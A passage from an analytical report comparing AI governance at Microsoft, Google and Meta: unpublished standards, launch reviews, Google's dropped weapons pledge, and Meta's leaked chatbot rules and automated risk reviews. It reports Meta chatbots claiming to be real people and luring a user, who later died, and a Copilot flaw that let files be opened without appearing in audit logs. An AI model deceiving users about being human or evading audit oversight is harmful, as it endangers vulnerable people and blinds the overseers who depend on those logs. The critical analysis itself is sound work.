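Microsoft gives more detail on one case, in which outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who opened what. A separate logging system had captured the activity, so investigators could search more than 90 million security logs. They found no evidence of harm to customers, and Microsoft fixed the fault. An assessment of the model alone would have been unlikely to catch the problem, because it lay in the connection between Copilot and the audit log.

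### What outsiders can no longer read

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the full text of the new Standard. At the start of December 2026, Microsoft's page on its principles still named the Standard and linked to "guidance", but did not include the new rules. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, covers a September 2 update to Microsoft's main responsible-AI page. Microsoft had replaced the reference to the previous year's transparency report and added a featured blog post. ConductAtlas files this page under the name "Microsoft Responsible AI Standard", so anyone using the service to follow the rules would see changes only to a web page about them.

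Critics could read Microsoft's 2022 Standard, separate its requirements from its recommendations, and see what happened when a team missed a target. AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, keeps a plain-text copy tagged with the risks and governance strategies it covers. Johnson and Heidari gave the Impact Assessment form to students and saw where the students struggled. Nobody outside the company can do the same with the new rules unless Microsoft shares them.

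The biggest loss from not having a public text of the new Standard is that outsiders can't see how it treats missed targets. Under the 2022 Standard, a team could release a hiring tool that failed its own fairness target, and the new one may have closed that loophole or widened it. Microsoft also plans to update the requirements regularly, and outsiders won't notice if it weakens one.

Microsoft now reports review counts, incident figures and case studies, and since January 2026 it has published 20 cards on individual applications and platforms. The card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, includes a glossary with a plain definition of an agent. These documents are more useful to a customer than a list of numbered goals would be. But Microsoft chooses which cases to publish, and the cards describe products without showing which rules their developers had to follow.

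Microsoft has reasons to keep some details private. Attackers could learn from exact test thresholds, and a rule that changes every few months is awkward to publish. Lawyers may also dislike a public rule that a plaintiff could later accuse the company of breaking. Microsoft could still publish an edited version, as it did in 2022.

Microsoft consulted outside experts through a firm called Ethical Resolve, partly to help shape the new Standard, and reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. But consulting selected experts in private doesn't let other people check the result.

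Microsoft has been more open about how its models should behave. On September 14, 2026, less than two weeks after describing the new Standard, it used Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) to invite public comments on a draft code of conduct for its in-house models. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that the draft sets boundaries for the models' behavior, and Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that it bans certain actions. The invitation does not extend to what Microsoft's teams must do before releasing a model.

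Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is also public, but it covers only threats to national security and large-scale public safety, and leaves other risks to the company's broader governance program. The rules on unfair hiring tools and emotional dependency are therefore in the document that outsiders can't read.

Microsoft's December 2026 policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* argues that credible assurance needs independent assessment as well as internal testing, and that "External scrutiny should increase as risk grows." The paper is mainly about the most advanced models, but the same argument applies fairly well to a hiring tool. Outside assessors could examine one much more easily if they had the current rules.

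## Google: public principles and internal launch reviews

Google publishes its AI principles and a yearly report on how it applies them. Readers can learn a fair amount about who reviews a product before launch, but very little about the requirements it must meet, because Google does not publish them in detail. For nearly seven years, the most specific public rule was a list of AI applications that Google said it would not pursue, but Google deleted that list in February 2025.

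### Seven objectives and four refusals

The principles came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a contract to supply the Pentagon with AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested and some resigned, according to Quartz. Google did not renew the contract, and it published its principles in 2018.

Seven of them were objectives, such as being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. They were as general as Microsoft's, but Google also said it would not design or deploy AI in four areas:

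- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The item on overall harm let Google proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so it wasn't really a ban. The weapons item was firmer but didn't rule out all military work. For example, a general-purpose chatbot's main purpose doesn't make it a weapon, even if a soldier uses it to help plan an attack. Google also kept the right to change the list. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints the full text, which includes the warning that "this list may evolve."

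Even so, an employee who objected to a weapons project could point to a sentence that said Google didn't build weapons.

### Reviews that worked like case law

Google's undated one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes how the early reviews worked. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas. They assessed the possible benefits and harms, consulted specialists in areas such as privacy and security, and decided whether Google should pursue the application. They could also recommend tests and changes. A council of senior executives made decisions that might affect several products.

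Google compared its internal reviews to case law because reviewers applied earlier decisions and each new decision could become a precedent. Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviews also draw on past cases.

By December 2018, Google had completed more than 100 reviews and found that most projects fit the principles. It modified some projects. For example, it changed research on lip-reading software to spell out the model's limits and the benefits for people who need assistance. It held back a few products, such as a general-purpose facial recognition service.

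In 2019, Google also announced an external advisory council whose members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,300 employees signed a petition to remove James, according to Biometric Update's *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy*. Google ended the council, saying it couldn't "function as we wanted". After that, reviewers could still consult outside experts, but internal bodies decided the cases.

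### Credit scores, celebrities and language models

The most useful account of how Google decided cases is in Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). By then, the system had three levels:

1. Product teams had their own specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety.
2. A central Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects from across the company. Cloud, health and hardware had review bodies of their own.
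3. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior executives, took the hardest cases and set policies that covered several product areas.

Google Cloud had one committee to review its own products and another to review custom AI projects for customers. The second committee's four senior executives had to agree on every decision, so any one of them could block a deal, or at least force the others to escalate the dispute.

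In 2019, Google Cloud's product committee considered tools for judging whether people were creditworthy. It concluded that a tool built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race, contrary to the principle on unfair bias. The committee reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion. Meanwhile, the custom-projects committee was assessing proposals for credit tools one at a time and rejecting many. In 2020, Cloud stopped developing custom credit tools until it could deal with the risks.

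Google's account of this case includes the type of product, the committee, the principle, the dates and the outcome. It omits the number and value of the deals but still explains a refusal better than almost anything Microsoft has published. It also shows how a series of individual refusals can become a general policy.

The executive council supported Google Cloud's 2018 decision not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service and advised the team to work on narrower tools. Cloud later built one that recognizes celebrities, got the council's approval, and released it with tight restrictions.

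In 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the council also considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It allowed research to continue "cautiously" but said Google should not launch such a model without a full AI Principles review.

### An image generator that Google held back

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) includes a detailed case study of Imagen, a model that creates images from text. Google worried about deepfakes and stereotypes, so at first it stopped the model from depicting people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could depict people.

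Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and tested whether existing software could pick out the ones that looked like photographs. The software worked well, so Google began to allow people in the images as long as no face looked photorealistic. Google still didn't release Imagen to the public. Early tests suggested that the model tended to generate people with lighter skin and followed Western gender stereotypes when it depicted people at work.

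Google said it conducted "hundreds" of reviews in 2022, including 11 of LaMDA, a language model for conversation. It said most reviews ended in approval if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions.

In 2023, the number of reviews more than doubled to over 500, and Google reviewed all its generative AI projects. It also reconsidered its restriction on generating photorealistic people. After weighing the risk of deepfakes against the benefits for small businesses and creators, it decided to make the technology available with strict testing and filters. Better safeguards may well have justified the change, but competitors' products had also put pressure on Google to lift the restriction, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

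In 2022, Google moved the review team into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, and in 2023 it was increasingly merging AI reviews into its general risk management. This probably helped reviewers cover more products, though it may also have made ethical questions just one of many things they checked.

### The February 2025 revision

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its principles with a version that had no list of forbidden applications. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, a Washington Post story by Tiku and De Vynck, reported that the old list was still online the previous Thursday. A Google spokesperson declined to answer the reporters' specific questions.

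Google announced the revision in a blog post that didn't mention the list. It said it was updating the principles because AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and because democratic governments and bodies such as the G7 had published their own frameworks, which companies could now consult. It also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should lead AI development, and it wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to create AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

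The national security point is a reason to do more defense work. The other points don't explain why Google had to remove the list, since a company can sell a general-purpose technology and still refuse to adapt it for weapons.

The new version has three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google also promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It said it would consider whether a project needed custom development or used widely available technology.

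The 2018 text already contained most of this, including the requirements to weigh benefits against risks and to consider how far Google was involved in a project. Google removed the provisions that could decide a case in advance, leaving those that require judgment.

Critics focused on the commitments Google had dropped. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), the US privacy organization EPIC objected to the vague new language. A Google worker quoted in Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025) said staff widely felt that the company shouldn't be in the "business of war". In Common Dreams' *Corporate War Machine*, a former member of Google's ethical AI staff predicted that Google would probably now deploy technology "that can kill people".

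That prediction was speculative, because dropping a ban doesn't commit a company to doing what it banned. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a criticism that is easier to check, arguing that Google had swapped a clear commitment for an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". This is a little harsh, since the old list also relied on general references to international law. But the new text mostly describes what Google will consider, instead of listing what it would not build as the old text did.

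### What reviewers lost

In 2022, Google was testing a framework to help reviewers apply its ban on unacceptable surveillance. With help from Business for Social Responsibility, an organization that specializes in human rights, Google settled on legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality as the minimum conditions for any acceptable use. Reviewers would consider the type of surveillance, then who would use it, then possible safeguards, such as a contract requiring customers to blur faces.

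Google used the framework to review Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images, and concluded that the social benefit outweighed the potential harm.

A harder case would be a transit authority that wanted custom software to follow individual passengers from camera to camera. In 2022, a reviewer could have argued that tracking everyone was disproportionate and therefore violated accepted norms. If colleagues agreed, Google's public list ruled out building the software, however many thefts it might solve. Since February 2025, a reviewer could still object on human rights grounds, but the disproportionate tracking now looks more like one risk to weigh against benefits such as solving thefts.

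The old rule was also ambiguous. Google acknowledged in 2022 that countries disagree about what counts as surveillance and that people interpret "norms" differently, so a determined sales team could probably have found a norm that allowed its deal.

Changing a principle also creates a problem for a system based on precedent. If reviewers had turned down a camera project in 2021 because of the surveillance ban, it is unclear whether that decision should still guide them now that the ban is gone. The credit decisions more clearly still apply, because they relied on the principle about unfair bias, and Google still had a goal of minimizing such bias in 2025. Google could have reviewed its old cases and recorded which ones still applied, but its 2026 report mentions neither such a review nor the surveillance framework.

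### The Pentagon agreement

On May 1, 2026, the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to stop the company from signing. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes lobbying senior colleagues and proposing a framework that went unevaluated. Turner also recalls Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, insisting that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". They may not have changed since the February 2025 version, but they have clearly changed since the original.

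Other employees left over military work. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left for this reason. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned. A BBC report quoted in *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) mentions several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were leaving.

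The 2018 list wouldn't necessarily have prevented the agreement, since people use classified networks for plenty of ordinary office work and the main purpose of a general-purpose model isn't to injure anyone. But under that list, the staff who objected could have demanded an answer to the specific question of whether Google's technology would directly help someone cause injury. Under the current principles, they had to argue that the risks were too high, and executives could simply disagree.

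### Who approves a launch in 2026

Google's February 2026 report describes separate routes for models and for the applications built on them.

| What Google is reviewing | Who reviews it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves the release |
| An application | Launch software, central expert risk reviews and various forums for applications | Reviews the launch |
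| Long-term questions about AGI | The AGI Futures Council | Advises management and the board |

It makes sense to review models and applications separately, because a model might be safe enough for adults at work but need extra protections in an app for children. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gives a few examples of requirements for applications. An application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to show where the content came from, such as Google's SynthID watermark. A product for minors may need parental supervision features. Google sets these requirements according to the product, its users, its capabilities and its outputs, but it doesn't publish the full set.

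In the 2025 report, Google also says that executives with expertise in responsible AI assess test results, safeguards and risks "before making a launch decision", so presumably they can block a launch. In the 2026 report, Google doesn't name the members of the DeepMind forum, explain how they vote or say whether a more senior executive can overrule them.

Google says only that applications go through its launch software "systematically". The software may block a release until the right people have approved it, or it may just organize the paperwork. A block like that might have stopped Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India.

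The AGI Futures Council advises Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its members come from both groups. They discuss subjects such as technical safety, international standards and how to spread the benefits of AGI, but they have no role in individual launches.

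Some shareholders had asked for more direct oversight. The proposal *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2024) would have made a board committee explicitly responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the AI principles. The AGI Futures Council includes some directors in long-term discussions, but the shareholders wanted directors to check whether the company was currently following its own rules.

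### 350 exercises and Gemini 3

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to make products produce harmful content, completed over 350 exercises in 2025. They covered text, audio, images, video and agents, and Google also used automated attacks to test more widely. In the previous year's report, Google reported over 150 exercises but didn't specify the period, so the two figures don't establish how much the work grew in a year.

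The count also measures only how often people looked for problems. Google doesn't report how many serious problems they found, how many it fixed before launch, or whether any exercise delayed a product.

Gemini 3 is Google's main example of a model review. Google says the model went through its most comprehensive set of safety evaluations so far. Internal teams attacked the model and reviewed it against the AI principles, Gemini's safety policies and the thresholds in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The UK AI Security Institute got early access, and the testing organizations Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed the model independently.

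According to Google, Gemini 3 was better than earlier models at resisting prompt injections and less prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Google also improved protections against misuse for cyberattacks.

The best part of this example is Google's use of outside testers. They have less reason than Google's own staff to want the launch to go ahead, although Google chose them and decided what to say about their work in its progress report. Google also published a separate report on how it tested Gemini 3 against its thresholds and why it considered the model safe to release, which lets critics challenge its reasoning.

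In the progress report, Google says that Gemini 3 passed review but doesn't say how large the improvements were or what the outside testers found. It also doesn't say whether the Launch Review forum asked for any changes or what result would have led the forum to refuse approval.

Google is more specific about the safeguards in its applications. When Gemini carries out tasks in the Chrome browser, a separate model checks each proposed action and can block it if it doesn't match what the user wanted. The user must also confirm purchases, social media posts and the use of passwords. These safeguards are sensible, and the confirmation rule is more precise than Microsoft's description of how Copilot Cowork gets permission. But Google doesn't say whether the product team planned the safeguards from the start or added them because of a review.

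### A new home for the responsibility team

Google's account of its reviews may be partly out of date. In August 2026, Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California to compete better with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Hassabis became chairman, a strategic role, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over leadership with a focus on delivering results quickly.

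Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that it would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

The move may make it easier for reviewers to criticize a model, because they don't report to the people building it. But global affairs has its own reasons to avoid bad news, and a team further from the developers may hear about problems later. Employees have raised concerns, but so far there is no public evidence that the team has missed a risk. It is also unclear whether the move changed who sits on the Launch Review forum.

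In February, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) called the AI principles Google's "north star". King was DeepMind's vice president for responsibility.

### Fewer refusals in the reports

Google's reports now contain more about how it tests AI and less about what it decided not to launch.

| Report | Number of reviews | Refused or held back | Changed after review |
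|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | Credit tools, general-purpose facial recognition | Celebrity recognition, released with tight restrictions |
| 2025 | Not given | No examples in the chapters on governance and testing | AlphaFold 3's risk assessment received feedback, but Google describes no resulting change |
| 2026 | Not given | No examples | Safeguards described, but not linked to reviewers' demands |

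The closest thing to a review case study in the 2025 report is its account of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules. Google consulted more than 50 outside experts during the model's development, partly about whether it could help someone create a biological threat. A council of senior employees then reviewed the risk assessment and gave feedback. Google doesn't say what the council questioned or whether the product changed as a result.

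None of the three reports gives the total number of reviews, so the 2021 report was not very open either. The 2022 and 2023 reports have the best figures. Google even promoted its 2022 report as explaining how it made "tough decisions on what or what not to launch".

The newer reports include more about outside testers, red teaming and safeguards for agents, all of which became more important as Google released more powerful models. But they include less about the launches Google refused or altered.

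The lack of examples doesn't prove that the reviews became weaker. Reviewers may now fix most problems before anyone has to refuse a launch, and Google may not want competitors to know what it tried to build. But confidentiality is a weak excuse for leaving out every example, since in 2021 Google explained its credit decisions in one paragraph without naming a customer.

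## Meta: a leaked chatbot rule book and automated risk reviews

Microsoft and Google chose which of their rules to publish, but Meta had no such choice in August 2025, when Reuters obtained its internal rules on what chatbots may say and quoted some of the worst passages. A few months earlier, NPR had obtained documents about a plan to let software make most of the decisions in Meta's risk reviews of products before launch. Journalists picked the extracts in both cases, but what they published is far more candid than anything in a transparency report.

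### A rule book made of examples

The chatbot document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", is more than 200 pages long and covers the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Jeff Horwitz described it in two Reuters stories, both included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Meta's staff and contractors used the standards when they built and trained the models. The standards rely largely on examples, which include sample prompts, answers that Meta considered acceptable or unacceptable, and the reasons for those judgments.

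Some entries are very specific. If a user asks for a topless picture of Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, the chatbot is allowed to respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead. Meta included both images and labeled the fish picture permissible and the topless one unacceptable.

Meta wrote that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the standards set a minimum. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that an answer meeting this minimum might be unfortunate but wouldn't lead Meta to adjust the model. If the people training a chatbot have no reason to correct a bad answer, the chatbot will probably keep giving it.

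### What Meta permitted and what it removed

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable | After Reuters asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | Romantic role play with a minor, and compliments on a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Meta removed the permission for flirting and romantic role play |
| Medicine | False information about treatments | Definitive advice, with wording such as "I recommend" | Not revised |
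| Race | Statements demeaning people for a protected characteristic, such as an argument that Black people are less intelligent | Other hate speech | Not revised |
| Public figures | A false story about a living royal's health, with a disclaimer | Sexualized images, even with a disclaimer | Not revised |
| Violent images | Adults, including elderly people, being punched or kicked | Death or gore | Not revised |

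The passages on minors drew the most criticism. Meta's chatbots were open to users aged 13 and over, but one of the examples labeled acceptable in the rule book involved an eight-year-old. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualizes children. He also admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

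In the medical example, the rules allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. Meta's stated reason was that "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Conversations began with a warning that answers might be inaccurate, but that is weak protection for a frightened patient. Meta could have banned invented cancer treatments without promising that its chatbots would always be right.

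Evelyn Douek, who studies companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would let its own product write such material about race. She distinguished between hosting a user's offensive post and generating the text, and said the law on generating it was unsettled. Meta may have carried over habits from moderating social media, where a company often has reasons to leave unpleasant speech alone. Those reasons are much weaker when the company's own system generates the speech.

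Horwitz also found no restriction in the standards on chatbots claiming to be real people or suggesting that users meet them. In March 2025, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with a cognitive impairment set off to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. The chatbot had told him it was real and given him an address in New York. He fell on the way and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

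A one-line rule against claiming to be human might have prevented this. Four months after the man's death, a Reuters reporter tested Meta's chatbots and found that they still flirted, suggested meetings and insisted they were real.

### How so many people signed off

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards. US Senator Markey singled out these approvals in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*. He had already urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots.

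According to Horwitz, Meta said the passages were a mistake and that senior policy staff never intended to authorize them. It's hard to see them as a simple slip, though, because they contained a general rule, sample answers and an explanation. Someone had to write all of that, and other people had to overlook it or agree with it.

Meta hasn't published an account of the approval process, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One plausible explanation is the document's length. Someone asked to approve 200 pages may read only the sections on their own specialty and assume that colleagues have read the rest. A lawyer might also look for legal risk and an engineer for rules too vague to train on, which could leave nobody responsible for asking whether Meta should want its product to do this.

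Another possibility is that reviewers treated anything without a clear ban as acceptable throughout the document, as Meta did when it allowed the false cancer advice because no existing policy prohibited it. But that approach can't fully explain the passages on minors, since Stone said Meta's policies did prohibit sexualized role play between adults and minors. Either the approvers didn't compare the document with those policies, or they thought "romantic" role play fell outside the ban.

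Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment.

In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general filed internal Meta emails and messages in a lawsuit against the company. According to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The headline is misleading because the claim came from the state's filing, not a court ruling.

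Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* reports that Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, supported stopping adults from creating underage romantic companions, and that Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also raised concerns about sexualized interactions. A February 2024 summary recorded Zuckerberg's view that companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, but that explicit conversations should be blocked for younger teenagers. Messages from March 2024 suggested that he opposed parental controls.

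Zuckerberg wrote none of these messages, and the state chose which ones to file. They also concern the companion products in general, so they don't show that anyone objected to the specific passages in the standards or that Zuckerberg saw those passages. Still, they make it less likely that Meta's problem was simply that too few people noticed the risk. Requiring more people to sign off does little if they know the chief executive wants fewer restrictions.

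Meta had also dissolved one group that might have objected, its Responsible AI unit, in late 2023. Alison Lee, a researcher who resigned from the unit shortly before, now works for a nonprofit whose design guidance warns against chatbots that pretend to be real people or initiate sexualized interactions with children.

### Rules that outsiders can read

Some of Meta's competitors publish their rules for model behavior. OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and asked the public for feedback. Like Meta's standards, it includes sample requests with better and worse answers. It bans sexual content involving minors outright.

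Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Most of the text explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, so that the model can handle cases the text doesn't cover. A few rules are absolute, including one against producing child sexual abuse material.

Explanations are useful because no list of examples can cover every case. Meta's standards, for instance, had a gap about chatbots posing as people. But explanations are harder to check, because two people could read the same passage about caring for a user's wellbeing and disagree about whether a reply complied with it. Meta's rules were bad, but its format of paired examples leaves less room for disagreement.

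The best argument for publishing a chatbot rule book is that it lets outsiders tell a malfunction from a policy. The Wall Street Journal had reported before August 2025 that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers. Readers couldn't know whether the chatbots were breaking Meta's rules or following them. If the rule book had been public, a parent or researcher could have checked, and the argument about the rule would have started much earlier.

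Outside readers can also prompt quick changes. Reuters sent its questions in early August, and by August 14 Meta had removed passages that its own reviewers had approved. Access to such documents also helps people who build on these models. Willison (2025), in *15th August 2025*, called them some of the best documentation of how the systems can be expected to behave, though he found it understandable that Meta had kept this one confidential.

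There are decent arguments on the other side:

- A detailed list of limits helps people who want to get around them. Someone who knew that a disclaimer made a false story acceptable could ask for the disclaimer and then delete it.
- Any rule book that deals seriously with abuse needs unpleasant examples, and critics can quote them without the context.
- Staff who expect the public to read their work may write vaguer rules, or settle hard cases in private messages instead.

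The worry about vaguer rules has some merit, because contractors would have less guidance, but it doesn't justify keeping everything secret. A company could publish its rules and a reasonable set of examples while withholding the examples that would help an attacker. Secrecy had no security value for the rule that did Meta the most damage, which allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

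Anthropic's published constitution shows readers only part of what shapes Claude, because the company also gives the model more specific guidelines.

Meta declined to give Reuters the updated standards. Stone said the revision was still under way, so the August 2025 stories describe a version that Meta may have changed considerably since.

### From human reviewers to an instant decision

Meta has a separate process for deciding whether a new feature is safe to launch. For years, teams of reviewers checked whether an update to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp might violate privacy, hurt minors or spread harmful content. Developers couldn't release the update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

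Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported on NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A slide describes the new process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system gives the team an "instant decision", which identifies the areas of risk and lists requirements for dealing with them.
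3. The team verifies that it has met the requirements.
4. The team launches.

People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

Meta's plan goes further than Microsoft's questionnaire because, for most projects, the answers lead straight to a decision and the team checks its own compliance.

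The weak point is the team's judgment about what counts as new. Suppose a team lets an existing chatbot start conversations as well as answer them. The team might describe this as a small change to notifications, while a child safety specialist would notice that the chatbot could now message teenagers late at night. As at Microsoft, the software would flag this risk only if someone had thought to ask about it.

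### What employees said, and Meta's reply

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts. Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He thought Meta could streamline its reviews with automation, but that too much automation would make them worse.

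A former executive, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, expected more launches with less scrutiny and therefore more risk. Another former employee called the plan almost "self-defeating", because outsiders examine each new Meta product closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. A current employee close to the reviews said the reviewers contribute "the human perspective of how things can go wrong".

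These people may have been defending their own jobs or those of former colleagues, so some caution is warranted. But their concern about incentives is convincing however good the AI system is, because the system relies on answers from people who want to launch.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would still use human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, had told staff in March that the company was "empowering product teams". But the internal documents show that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. A change in one of these areas could be low-risk, but a review is supposed to determine whether it is.

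Meta also said it audits the automated decisions. Audits are a sensible safeguard, but they are slow to find rare problems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software approves 900 changes a month, five of them have a serious flaw, and Meta audits a random 5%. The auditors would find one flawed change every four months on average, while about 20 flawed changes launched. Meta could do better by auditing the riskiest categories more heavily, and it may already do so. NPR's article didn't include an error rate or a sample size.

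Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee who now runs a consulting firm, was more positive. She said that people have limited time and that automated systems could reduce duplicated work, provided humans checked them. That seems right for routine changes such as new button colors, because reviewing them leaves people with less attention for riskier products such as companion chatbots.

The leaked standards complicate the case for human review, because many people approved them, but they complicate the case for automation even more. Software that checks products against written rules can only be as good as the rules. If Meta's system had checked a companion chatbot against the Content Risk Standards in early 2025, it would have found romantic role play with minors listed as acceptable, which might at least have shocked a human reviewer.

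The plan makes an exception for the European Union, where Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data, according to an internal announcement. This is probably because the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police their services more strictly. As a result, the same feature could get closer scrutiny before reaching teenagers in the EU than in the United States.

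### The order behind the privacy reviews

Meta's privacy reviews aren't entirely voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has supervised the company's handling of personal data since a 2012 settlement. The FTC later accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of breaking that settlement. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in 2020 and lasts 20 years.

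As the FTC's *Order to Show Cause* sets out, the 2020 order requires Meta to conduct and document a privacy review of every new or modified product before putting it into use. It also requires an independent committee of Meta's board to oversee privacy. According to FTC guidance, the committee must meet an outside assessor every quarter without management present. Only this committee can remove the company's privacy compliance officers.

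According to the FTC (2019), Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also each certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order. A false certification exposes them to individual civil and criminal penalties. Microsoft and Google describe nothing comparable in their review systems.

The order concerns privacy, so it does much less to protect the other reviews that Meta planned to automate. For example, it wouldn't obviously stop the company from weakening or abolishing a review of whether a chatbot harms teenagers. Even for privacy, it is unclear whether an instant decision by software satisfies the duty to review a product. The assessor could object if the automated reviews were superficial, but the public doesn't see most of the assessor's work.

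The assessor has criticized Meta before. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), Meta described its new Privacy Review team and acknowledged that the first assessment had identified areas for improvement. In May 2023, the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully with the order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found. It proposed tougher terms, including a halt to new product launches until the assessor confirmed that the privacy program met the order's requirements.

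Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) rejected the allegations. The company expected to have spent more than $5 billion on its privacy program by the end of that year, and said the current assessment had already taken over 200,000 audit hours. These figures measure effort and are not a response to the assessor's specific criticisms.

The dispute then stalled over who could change the order. Meta argued that only a federal court could. The FTC (2024) decided that it had the authority itself, and a district judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the matter. In May 2025 an appeals court, in an opinion by Randolph (2025), disagreed with the judge and sent the case back to him.

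Meta then renewed its request to block the FTC's proceedings, and the US government opposed it in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told the judge his court had exclusive jurisdiction. The tougher terms that the FTC proposed more than three years ago don't appear to have taken effect, and Meta has had time to redesign the reviews they were meant to strengthen.

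### Fewer reviewers

In October 2025, Meta reportedly laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo in which Protti described a move from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process". The cuts affected program managers for product risk, among others, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. People Matters reported that Protti again promised that human judgment would remain critical for "novel and complex issues".

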